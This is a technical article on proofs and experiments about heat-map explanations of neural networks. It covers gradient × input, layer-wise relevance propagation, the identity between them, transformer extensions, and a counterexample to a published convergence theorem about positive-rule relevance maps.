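# Proofs about heat-map explanations of neural networks, and when to trust them

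## Heat maps and the two ways of studying them

In machine learning, a heat map is an array of scores, one for each pixel or other feature of an input, meant to show how much each feature mattered for a neural network's output. A heat map laid in colour over a photograph might mark the ears and muzzle of an animal that the network classified as a dog. Researchers also call it a saliency map or an attribution map. They have proposed dozens of methods for computing such maps, and practitioners use the maps to look for errors in a classifier or to locate evidence in an image. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) mentions a study that applied one method to brain scans to locate a network's evidence for Alzheimer's disease.

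The methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the features in the same order. Researchers have tried to judge the methods in two ways. Some use algebra or probability to derive properties of a map from the formula that produces it. Others run the method on actual networks, change something, and measure how the map changes.

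### The network and its gradient

A feed-forward network passes its input through a chain of layers, once, from first to last. Write $h_0 = x$ for the input, a list of $d$ numbers. Each layer $l$ multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights $W_l$ and adds a list of constants $b_l$, the biases:

$$a_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad h_l = \max(0, a_l).$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, separately for each neuron. The last layer, $n$, has no ReLU. Its output $f(x) = a_n$ contains one raw score per class, and $f_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$. Classifiers usually then turn the logits into probabilities with a softmax, which most analyses of heat maps leave out. Convolutional layers, the standard building block of image classifiers, fit the same formula because a convolution is a matrix multiplication. Wang, Zhang and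 colleagues write the network in this form in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Sixt and colleagues fold the biases into the weight matrices and put a ReLU on the last layer too. The extra ReLU changes nothing as long as the logit is positive.

The simplest heat map is the gradient, the derivative of the logit with respect to each input value. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 where its input is positive and 0 where it is negative. Put these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix $M_l$, the mask of layer $l$, and the chain rule gives

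$$\nabla_x f_k = W_1^\top M_1\, W_2^\top M_2 \cdots W_{n-1}^\top M_{n-1}\, W_n^\top e_k ,$$

where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Read from right to left, the product starts at the logit and goes back to the input, with one weight matrix per layer and a mask between each matrix and the next.

A network with two pixels, three hidden neurons, one logit and no biases is enough to see this at work. Let

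$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden neurons compute 5, 3 and −3. The ReLU sets the −3 to zero, so the logit is $2\cdot 5 - 1\cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 0 = 7$. In the backward pass, $W_2^\top$ is $(2, -1, 4)$, and the mask replaces the 4 with 0 because the ReLU set the third neuron to zero. Multiplying $(2, -1, 0)$ by $W_1^\top$ gives the gradient $(2\cdot 3 - 1\cdot 1,\ 2\cdot(-1) - 1\cdot 1) = (5, -3)$. Raising the first pixel from 2 to 2.1 confirms the first derivative, since the logit rises from 7 to 7.5, five times the change in the pixel. Multiplying each derivative by its pixel's value gives the map called gradient × input, here $(10, -3)$, which reflects both the size of each pixel's value and the logit's sensitivity to it.

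### Three changes to the backward pass

Many popular methods, called modified backpropagation, still work backwards from the logit to the input but replace the true derivative with another rule. The quantity they pass backwards is called relevance.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the largest family, usually shortened to LRP. The logit's own value is the relevance at the output, and each neuron shares out its relevance among the neurons that fed it. Let $z_{ij} = h_i w_{ji}$ be the contribution of neuron $i$ in layer $l-1$ to neuron $j$ in layer $l$, with $w_{ji}$ the weight between them. The z-rule shares relevance in proportion to these contributions, signs included:

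$$R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{m} z_{mj} + b_j}\, R_j^{(l)} .$$

When a denominator comes close to zero the shares become enormous, so Bach and colleagues also give a version with a small stabilising constant ε, known as ε-LRP. The positive rule drops every negative contribution before sharing. Writing $z^+$ for $\max(0,z)$ and leaving biases aside, it is

$$R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{m} z_{mj}^+}\, R_j^{(l)} .$$

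Papers call it $z^+$ or α1β0. The second name comes from a more general rule that weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β.

For either rule, the fractions form a matrix $Z_l$, and the backward pass is again a product, $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n$, applied to the relevance at the output. Unlike the weight matrices, the $Z_l$ depend on the input, since the contributions do. No masks are needed, because a neuron with zero output contributes nothing to the layer above and so receives no relevance from it. Under the positive rule, all entries of every $Z_l$ are nonnegative.

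Guided backpropagation stays closer to the gradient. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted sharp pictures of what excites neurons in the upper layers of a network without pooling layers (layers that shrink an image by summarising small patches). Write $g_l$ for the signal that arrives at $h_l$ on the way back, starting with $g_{n-1} = W_n^\top e_k$. The ordinary gradient follows $g_{l-1} = W_l^\top M_l\, g_l$. Guided backpropagation follows

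$$g_{l-1} = W_l^\top \,[M_l\, g_l]^+ ,$$

so a value survives only if the neuron was active on the way forward and the signal reaching it on the way back is positive. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to stop the signal from neurons that lower the activation under study, and they note that the result is not a true gradient. No fixed chain of matrices describes it either, because the entries that the extra ReLU removes depend on the signal passing through.

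On the small network the methods give these maps:

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| z-rule | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| Positive rule | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 6 | −2 | 4 |

The hidden neurons contribute 10, −3 and 0 to the logit. Only the first contribution is positive, so the positive rule assigns the whole 7 to the first neuron. That neuron received 6 from the first pixel and −1 from the second, so the rule then assigns all 7 to the first pixel. The second pixel's score in the positive rule's row is therefore zero, even though each unit of that pixel lowers the logit by 3. Guided backpropagation changes the signal $(2, -1, 0)$ to $(2, 0, 0)$, which removes the second hidden neuron from the explanation.

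### Completeness and the missing ground truth

Three of the five maps sum to 7, the logit. This property is called completeness. It comes in two forms: the scores sum to the logit, $\sum_i R_i = f_k(x)$, or to its difference from the logit at a baseline $x'$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} R_i = f_k(x) - f_k(x') ,$$

where the baseline is an input that represents the absence of anything to see, often a black image. In the small network the logit at $x' = 0$ is 0 and the two forms coincide. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, fix one baseline in their definition, and some such choice is unavoidable, since a single map cannot sum to two different numbers when two baselines have different logits.

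Completeness lets us read a map as a division of the logit among the pixels, but it barely constrains that division. Wang and colleagues point out that there are $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction, so there are infinitely many solutions. For the small network, $(3.5, 3.5)$ satisfies completeness just as well as $(10, -3)$. Bach and colleagues warn of a complete map in which every pixel has the same sign as the prediction, so that no part of the image could ever count as evidence against it.

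A classifier's predictions can be checked against labels, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that explanations have no comparable ground truth. More annotation would not provide it. Wang and colleagues trace the difficulty to the lack of a rigorous mathematical definition of "importance". Intuitively, removing an important pixel should change the output. But removal also makes the image unnatural, so a drop in the score may come from the missing pixel or from the unnaturalness of the image.

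Human markings can't establish whether a heat map is accurate, because they show where an object is, not what a network used. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An accurate heat map for that classifier would mark the snow, so it would score badly against an outline of the animal. Researchers can also plant the evidence themselves, for instance by inserting artificial lesions into medical images, so that they know where it is. But *Feature salience* (2026) cautions that planted structures that stand out visually may make the methods under test look better than they are.

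Most evaluations therefore use a substitute test, removing the high-scoring pixels and checking whether the model's performance falls. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) describes this strategy as common. The outcome depends on design choices, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists as the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the experimenter tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true one. A proof avoids this problem because it derives what a formula must produce. An experiment that compares a method's map only with another map from the same method also avoids it.

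### Induction over layers, and four kinds of result

Many of the proofs use induction because the backward pass repeats one step at every layer. The prover shows that a claim holds at the output, and that if it holds at any layer, it also holds at the layer below. The claim then holds at the input, however many layers there are.

Completeness of the z-rule in a network without biases makes a short example. At the output the relevance is $f_k(x)$ for neuron $k$ and zero for the others, so it sums to the logit. Suppose it sums to the logit at layer $l$. Summing the z-rule over all neurons $i$ of the layer below and exchanging the order of summation gives

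$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)}\, \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{\sum_m z_{mj}} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} ,$$

which is the logit again. (A neuron whose denominator is exactly zero carries no relevance, so it can be left out of the sum.)

The weights are variables in this argument, so the conclusion holds whether the network is trained or has random weights, and whether the input is a photograph or noise. Sarpong and Commey call a claim that a method satisfies such a property "a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about a particular dataset or architecture", but this result does depend on the architecture. Bach and colleagues show that a neuron with a bias passes on only the fraction $1 - b_j/a_j$ of its relevance, so the step from layer to layer fails in a network with biases. Because the property also holds for random weights, the property cannot by itself show that a map reflects anything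 the network has learned.

Results about heat maps can be divided into four kinds by how broadly they apply. One kind, the exact identity, states that two methods give the same map for every input and every choice of weights within some class of networks. Sarpong and Commey list one between ε-LRP and gradient × input for ReLU networks without biases, and the table shows the case where ε is zero. Such a claim is easy to check by computer, since a single discrepancy larger than rounding error would refute it.

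Approximation theorems for random networks are a weaker kind of result. They assume the weights are drawn at random and bound how far the heat map is likely to be from some known object. Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel analysed guided backpropagation this way, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) summarises their finding as partial recovery of the input image. Experiments are needed to test whether such a result also holds for trained weights.

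A limit with growing depth describes what a map approaches as the number of layers goes to infinity. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, a product of non-negative matrices tends towards a rank-1 matrix, which sends every vector to a multiple of the same fixed vector. Actual networks have finitely many layers, and Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that in a finite product later layers may still change the direction of the result, so how close a given network comes to the limit has to be measured.

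Uniqueness and impossibility theorems start from a list of desirable properties rather than a formula. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a simple uniqueness result in two lines. Suppose a method is complete for some baseline $x'$ and gives zero to any feature that never affects the output. If the function depends on only one feature, all the other features score zero, so completeness requires that feature's score to be the whole difference $f(x) - f(x')$, and only one map is possible. Impossibility theorems show that no method with the listed properties can also do something else that users want. Both kinds of result are only as convincing as the reasons for wanting the listed properties.

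### The randomisation test

The main experimental counterpart to these proofs is the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. The experimenter computes a heat map for a trained network and an input, replaces some of the trained weights with random ones, computes the map again for the same input, and measures how similar the two maps are. If the map stays the same when the weights change, it does not depend on those weights and cannot help to debug them. The cascading version starts with the layer nearest the output and works down until no trained weights are left, with a new map computed at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, an image classifier. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact, to isolate each layer's influence. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and with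 two measures of visual structure. A companion test randomises the data instead. The experimenter shuffles the training labels, trains a second network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

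## An exact identity: one form of relevance propagation equals gradient × input

On the small network above, the z-rule and gradient × input gave the same map, (10, −3). The two maps are equal in every ReLU network without biases, whatever the weights and the input. The z-rule divides at every neuron, but the divisions cancel, leaving gradient × input.

### The proof

Write $f$ for the logit being explained. The claim is that in every layer, each neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the logit with respect to that activation:

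$$R_j^{(l)} = h_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j} .$$

In the input layer $h_j$ is a pixel value, and the right-hand side is gradient × input.

The induction starts at the output. The chosen logit has relevance $f$, which equals its value times 1, the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself. The other logits have relevance zero, and the derivative of $f$ with respect to them is also zero.

Now suppose the claim holds in layer $l$, and take a neuron $j$ there. Without biases, the z-rule's denominator $\sum_m z_{mj}$ is the neuron's value before the ReLU. If the neuron is active, the ReLU leaves that value alone and the denominator equals $h_j$. Neuron $i$ in the layer below then receives from it

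$$\frac{h_i w_{ji}}{h_j}\cdot h_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j} = h_i\, w_{ji}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j} .$$

If neuron $j$ is inactive, $h_j$ is zero, so its relevance is zero and it passes on nothing. Adding up what neuron $i$ receives gives

$$R_i^{(l-1)} = h_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ji}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j} = h_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i} .$$

The last step is the chain rule, with the mask removing the inactive neurons. The claim therefore holds one layer further down, and eventually at the input. (The one exception is a logit of exactly zero. The z-rule then has nothing to share out, while gradient × input can still give positive and negative scores that cancel.)

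For a second worked example, take the input $x = (1, 2)$ and the network

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - 0.5x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ -x_1 + x_2), \qquad f = 3h_1 - h_2 .$$

Both hidden neurons have activation 1, so $f = 2$. The derivatives with respect to the two pixels are $3\cdot 2 - (-1) = 7$ and $3\cdot(-0.5) - 1 = -2.5$, and multiplying them by the pixel values gives 7 and −5. The z-rule first assigns 3 to the first hidden neuron and −1 to the second. The first neuron received 2 and −1 from the pixels, a total of 1, so it passes 6 and −3 back to them. The second received −1 and 2, also a total of 1, so it passes back 1 and −2. The pixel scores are again 7 and −5, which sum to $f = 2$.

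### What a bias does

Add a bias of 1 to the first hidden neuron. Its activation rises to 2 and the logit to 5. The derivatives stay the same, so gradient × input still gives (7, −5), which now falls short of the logit by 3. The z-rule's map depends on what happens to the bias in the denominator:

| Treatment of the bias | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the denominator | 13 | −8 | 5 |
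| Included in the denominator | 7 | −5 | 2 |
| Included, with its share split equally between the pixels | 8.5 | −3.5 | 5 |

The first hidden neuron now has relevance 6. Without the bias, its denominator is still $2 - 1 = 1$, so it passes on 12 and −6. With the bias, the denominator is 2, and the neuron passes on 6 and −3. The remaining 3 goes to the bias and never reaches a pixel.

Including the bias preserves the identity but loses completeness, and leaving it out does the reverse. No rule can keep both for the pixels, because gradient × input is itself incomplete here, and so is any method equal to it.

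Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, favour treating each bias as an extra neuron with activation 1 and regarding its relevance as preserved, following Bach and colleagues. The map for the example is then (7, −5, 3), which sums to 5 and agrees with gradient × input, although the third score belongs to the bias rather than to a pixel. For strict completeness, they mention splitting the bias's share equally or excluding the bias.

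Excluding the bias from the denominator can make the scores very large. If a neuron receives 2 and −1.9 from two pixels and has a bias of 1, its activation is a moderate 1.1. Without the bias, the denominator is only 0.1, so the neuron passes on 20 and −19 times its own relevance. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) still omits the bias-related term, on the grounds that a bias carries no information specific to the input.

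### Three published versions

In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) derived the identity by cancelling the denominators across two consecutive layers. Their derivation needs the bias in the denominator, a stabilising constant ε that tends to zero, and a starting relevance equal to the value before any final softmax or sigmoid. They also require all activation functions to be piecewise linear, but this condition is too weak, because each linear piece must lie on a line through the origin, as both pieces of the ReLU do. For example, a ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but it outputs 6 for an input of 8, so the z-rule passes the signal back with a factor of 6/8, whereas the true derivative is zero. The step they work out uses the ordinary ReLU, for which the argument is sound.

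Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) proved the identity by induction over layers in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, treating biases as input neurons with constant value 1. Their proof allows ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. The identity still holds with max-pooling because both methods send everything back to the neuron that supplied the largest value.

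*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves the most general version. For an activation function $\varphi$, ε-LRP equals gradient × input if the backward pass uses the ratio $\varphi(a)/a$ instead of the derivative $\varphi'(a)$ at every neuron. The proof includes the bias in the denominator and neglects ε. The rule in the main text mistakenly puts the bias inside the sum over inputs, where it would count once per input, but the proof in the appendix correctly puts it outside. For a ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1 when $a$ is positive and both 0 when it is negative, so ε-LRP equals ordinary gradient × input.

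Ancona and colleagues also show that ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with an all-zero baseline in a network without biases whose activation functions satisfy $\varphi(0) = 0$. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, shares out the difference between each neuron's activation and its activation on a reference input.

These results do not cover the positive rule, because its denominators contain only the positive contributions and so do not cancel against the activations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that Ancona and colleagues' unification omits the αβ family, to which this rule belongs.

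### Smooth activations and the stabilising term

When the activation function is not a ReLU, comparing the ratio $\varphi(a)/a$ with the derivative $\varphi'(a)$ shows how far the two methods differ. For tanh at $a = 2$, the ratio is about 0.48 and the derivative about 0.07. For the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU common in language models, the values at $a = 1$ are 0.84 and 1.08. Neither ratio becomes large near zero, because both functions pass through the origin. The sigmoid's ratio does become large there, because the sigmoid is 0.5 at zero. At $a = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25, and at $a = -0.01$ the ratio is about −50. A tiny change in the neuron's input can therefore reverse the sign of a very large score.

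The stabilising term ε has a milder effect. Adding it to the denominator multiplies the relevance an active neuron passes on by $a/(a+\varepsilon)$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation. For ε = 0.01, this factor is 99 per cent at an activation of 1 but only half at an activation of 0.01. Weakly active neurons therefore count for less, the map no longer sums exactly to the logit, and the identity becomes an approximation that improves as ε shrinks.

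Ancona and colleagues tested these predictions on networks for handwritten digits, small colour images, photographs and film reviews. They set random groups of $n$ features to zero, using 100 groups for each $n$, and measured the correlation between the drop in the output and the sum of the group's scores, averaged over a thousand inputs per dataset. With ReLUs, ε-LRP and gradient × input performed identically, as they must. With sigmoid or softplus, another smooth function that is positive at zero, ε-LRP failed to give meaningful maps, although these networks classified about 98 per cent or more of the test digits correctly. Ancona and colleagues suspect that the huge ratios near zero concentrated the scores on a few pixels.

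The experiment also shows that agreement between methods does not guarantee quality. On Inception v3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a feature's effect, and their maps were noisy. On a very shallow network for film reviews, every method gave the same scores and the correlation was close to perfect. That network behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing independently, and all the compared methods coincide on a linear model.

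### Normalisation and attention

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain two components that the proof does not cover. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, where the weights themselves depend on the tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

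Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, rewrote gradient × input as a relevance rule and checked, component by component, whether the total relevance stays the same. A scaling argument explains much of what they found. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the logit. For any function with this property, the scores $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ sum to $f$. LayerNorm removes scale, so doubling its input leaves its output almost unchanged and the scores sum to almost zero. Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of relevance left after LayerNorm is

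$$\frac{\delta}{\delta + \mathrm{Var}[x]} ,$$

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and δ equal to $10^{-6}$, about a millionth remains. In attention, under the simplifying assumption that certain averages are zero, they find an extra term that depends on the covariance between the tokens and the quantities that determine the attention weights. This term is unlikely to vanish, since those quantities are functions of the tokens.

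They propose treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants while computing the explanation. Attention and LayerNorm then become linear, so the z-rule applies. Because the z-rule equals gradient × input on linear layers, a programmer can implement it by marking those quantities as constant and running ordinary gradient × input. One drawback is that no relevance can flow back through the attention weights, so a token that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere receives no relevance for doing so.

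AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, does propagate relevance through the attention weights. The main obstacle is multiplication, because gradient × input assigns the full relevance of a product $u = ab$ to both $a$ and $b$, which doubles the total. AttnLRP therefore gives each factor half. It applies gradient × input unchanged to the softmax that produces the attention weights. Some relevance disappears there, which Achtibat and colleagues justify by analogy with a bias, since a softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ in every position.

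Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, gave a full set of proofs that both approaches equal gradient × input with a modified backward pass. To halve the relevance of a product, for example, they write the product as the sum of two halves and mark one half as constant, which halves the derivative without changing the output. For AttnLRP, this method ran roughly 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the earlier software that computed relevance explicitly. To catch programming errors, they suggest setting all biases to zero and checking that the scores sum to the logit.

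Later work takes the modified gradient for granted. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses it to trace how relevance moves between tokens in language models. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses it in forecasting models, though it notes that its version matches ε-LRP only up to a rescaling of each layer. *RelP* (2025) uses relevance propagation to find circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out a task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes that method as gradient × input with changed backward rules, and adds that researchers studying the internals of language models had already rediscovered plain gradient × input and called it "attribution patching".

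The modification matters a great deal. Arras and colleagues tested the methods on sentences in which a language model had correctly predicted a singular or plural verb. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | Plain gradient × input | LRP with constant attention weights | AttnLRP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
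| BERT-base | 29.2 | 68.8 | 77.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 26.2 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.5 | 69.0 | 88.4 | 24.1 |

On GPT-2, plain gradient × input did no better than chance. The test assumes that the model relied on the subject, which is plausible for verb agreement but not certain. Achtibat and colleagues, who developed AttnLRP, also found that plain gradient × input did poorly in a deletion test that doesn't need this assumption. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with Llama 2, it scored 0.18, compared with 7.85 for LRP with constant attention weights and 10.93 for AttnLRP. A random baseline scored near zero. Which set of modifications is best remains open. AttnLRP was ahead on BERT and Llama but behind on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the architectures are so similar.

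### Shared strengths and faults

Where the identity holds, the two methods produce the same numbers, so any test gives both the same result. For example, if gradient × input fails the randomisation test on some ReLU network, the z-rule with biases in its denominators also fails it.

The z-rule also shares the merits of gradient × input. For a given image, a ReLU network computes a linear function, because the image fixes which neurons are active. Kindermans and colleagues conclude from the identity that the z-rule divides up the function the network computes at that image. Without the identity, a user might doubt this, because the rule's inventors designed it by hand.

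Kindermans and colleagues also showed that noise in the input degrades the z-rule's map. They trained a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 200 neurons and added increasing amounts of random noise to the images. Without noise the map was crisp, partly because the background pixels were zero, which made their scores zero. With more noise the map deteriorated, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. The study was small and judged the maps by eye, but the result is unsurprising, because multiplying by a noisy pixel value puts the noise into the score. Zero pixels can also hide relevant areas. For a handwritten 4, the gradient marked the gap between the two upright strokes, where extra ink would turn the digit into a 9. Gradient × input and the z-rule cannot mark that gap if its pixels are zero.

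Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with two inputs and a single ReLU. When both inputs are 0, the output is 0.5. When both are −1, the ReLU is inactive and the output drops to 0.1. The derivatives at −1 are zero, so gradient × input gives both inputs a score of zero even though the output fell by four-fifths. In a second example, they trained a network to detect DNA sequences containing the patterns GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they display, gradient × input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT found both patterns. They used these examples to criticize gradients, but by their own equivalence the z-rule has the same weakness.

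Agreement between the two methods on a ReLU network is therefore not independent evidence that their scores are right. In the worked example without a bias, both score the first pixel at 7, but setting that pixel to zero lowers the logit by only 4, from 2 to −2, because the first hidden neuron switches off. Both score the second pixel at −5, but setting it to zero raises the logit by 4, to 6, so its effect is −4. The scores (4, −4) would predict each removal correctly, but they sum to 0, while removing both pixels lowers the logit by 2. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compared can predict the effect of removing every possible group of features unless the network behaves linearly.

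## A limit theorem: why maps built from positive contributions ignore later layers

The positive rule, which the identity with gradient × input does not cover, has a different weakness: it can produce nearly the same map for different classes. Sixt and colleagues used the rule to draw two maps of one photograph, one explaining the logit for "Persian cat" and the other the logit for "King Charles spaniel". The network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by 3 dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below. They scaled both maps to the same range and took the L1 norm of the difference, which is the sum of the absolute differences. It was 0.000371, and the two maps looked the same to the eye.

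Sixt and colleagues explain this with a theorem about products of non-negative matrices. The theorem is false as stated, but a corrected version holds for the positive rule and also gives a convergence rate.

### One column for each class

Under the positive rule, the backward pass applies the product of the layers' matrices to a list with the logit $f_k$ in position $k$ and zeros everywhere else:

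$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, f_k e_k .$$

The map for class $k$ is the logit times column $k$ of the product. If all the columns point in the same direction, the maps for all classes have the same pattern and differ only by a scalar factor. The product is then a rank-1 matrix, $C = c\,\gamma^\top$, which turns any vector $v$ into $(\gamma^\top v)\,c$. Software normalises heat maps before displaying them, which removes the size of the factor and leaves only its sign. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of a network, the positive rule's map sometimes changed sign.

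Suppose the product of the first ten matrices is already close to rank 1. The map is then close to a multiple of $c$, whatever relevance arrives from layer 11. The vector $c$ depends on the weights of the first ten layers and on their activations, which the forward pass computes before it reaches layer 11. Randomizing the weights of every later layer would therefore leave the map's pattern almost unchanged, even though those layers determine which class the network predicts.

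Sixt and colleagues argue geometrically that a product of non-negative matrices tends towards rank 1. Each column of $A_1A_2$ is a combination of the columns of $A_1$, with non-negative coefficients taken from $A_2$, so the new columns lie inside the cone that the old ones span. Multiplying by a third matrix gives columns inside the new cone, and so on. If the cones narrow to a single ray, all columns end up pointing along it.

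Nested cones do not have to narrow, however. Multiplying by the identity matrix, for example, leaves the cone unchanged. Theorem 1 of the paper therefore requires an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices to approach a limit matrix that has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Under these conditions, the product of the sequence converges to a rank-1 matrix.

Two non-negative columns are orthogonal exactly when no row is positive in both. The condition therefore requires any two neurons in a layer to receive a positive contribution from at least one common input. Sixt and colleagues find that dense layers meet it. The requirement of a limit is harder to interpret, because a real network has finitely many layers, often of different widths, and nothing in training makes their matrices converge.

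### A counterexample

Take every matrix in the sequence to be

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 1 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sequence is constant, so it has a limit. No entry is negative, no column is zero, and all four columns are positive in the first two rows, so no two are orthogonal. By Theorem 1 the columns of $A^n$ should line up. The first two are identical throughout, but the third and fourth never line up:

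| Power | Third column | Fourth column | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | (1, 1, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 2) | 0.33 |
| $A^2$ | (3, 3, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 0, 4) | 0.53 |
| $A^3$ | (7, 7, 8, 0) | (7, 7, 0, 8) | 0.60 |
| Limiting direction | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.67 |

A cosine of 1 would mean that the columns point the same way. Here the angle between them falls from about 71 degrees towards a limit of about 48. If the columns belonged to two classes, their heat maps would remain different at any depth.

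The growth of the entries is not the cause. Halving every entry of $A$ gives a matrix that still satisfies all the conditions, and its powers converge to a matrix of rank 2, with two zero columns and the columns (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1).

The error is in the proof in the paper's appendix, which tracks the cosine between columns. The proof rescales the columns of the running product to length one but doesn't adjust the coefficients that combine them, as rescaling requires. In the example, each new third column is the old first column plus the old second column plus twice the old third. The first two columns are also part of the mixture that forms the new fourth column, so they bring the third and fourth closer in direction. But the first two stay at length 0.71, while the third roughly doubles in length at every step. In terms of columns of length one, the first two make up 22 per cent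 of the mixture at the first multiplication, 11 per cent at the second and 5 per cent at the third, and this share falls too quickly for the angle between the third and fourth columns to close.

*Projective convergence of columns for inhomogeneous products of matrices with nonnegative entries* (Olivier and Thomas, 2009) gives a sufficient condition for the direction of every nonzero column to converge in a product of non-negative matrices. Even then, the columns may fall into groups with different limiting directions, each group becoming negligibly small compared with the one before. Part of the condition is that, for any two columns of certain partial products, one must be positive in every row where the other is positive. The third and fourth columns of $A^n$ violate this at every power, since each has a positive entry where the other has a zero.

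Theorem 1 seems to have no published correction, and this counterexample seems to have no published source, so readers may want to repeat the arithmetic. The last revision of the paper by Sixt and colleagues, from February 2024, keeps the wording of the conference version. The abstract of Sixt's dissertation (2024) restates that many modified backpropagation methods fail the randomisation test and mentions no change to the theory.

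### A version that holds for the positive rule

The positive rule cannot produce the matrix $A$, because the columns of $A$ sum to 1, 1, 4 and 4, while every column of a positive-rule matrix sums to 1. Each column lists the fractions into which the rule divides one neuron's relevance, and these sum to 1 as long as biases are left out of the denominators and every neuron carrying relevance has at least one positive contribution. Because the column sums are fixed, no column can outgrow the others, and the argument can be repaired.

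Define the overlap of two columns $u$ and $v$ as the sum of their entrywise minima, $\sum_i \min(u_i, v_i)$. It is 1 if the columns are equal and 0 if no row is positive in both. Suppose that any two columns in a layer overlap by at least $o$. Let $P$ be the product of the matrices below this layer, and let $D$ be the largest L1 distance between two columns of $P$. The new layer turns its own columns $u$ and $v$ into $Pu$ and $Pv$. Write $m$ for the list of their entrywise minima. Then

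$$Pu - Pv = P(u-m) - P(v-m),$$

since the common part $m$ cancels. The remainders $u-m$ and $v-m$ have no negative entries, and each sums to 1 minus the overlap of $u$ and $v$. So $P(u-m)$ is that number times a weighted average of the columns of $P$, and the same is true of $P(v-m)$. Two weighted averages of columns cannot lie further apart than the two most distant columns. The distance between $Pu$ and $Pv$ is therefore at most $(1-o)D$.

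In a single layer, the distance between two columns is twice 1 minus their overlap, which is at most $2(1-o)$. By induction, the largest distance after $n$ layers is at most

$$2\,(1-o)^n .$$

A matrix with the columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7) illustrates the bound. The row minima are 0.3 and 0.4, so the overlap is 0.7 and each further layer should multiply the distance between the columns by 0.3. That distance starts at 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Squaring the matrix gives the columns (0.48, 0.52) and (0.39, 0.61), which are 0.18 apart. The third power gives (0.444, 0.556) and (0.417, 0.583), which are 0.054 apart. Both columns approach (3/7, 4/7).

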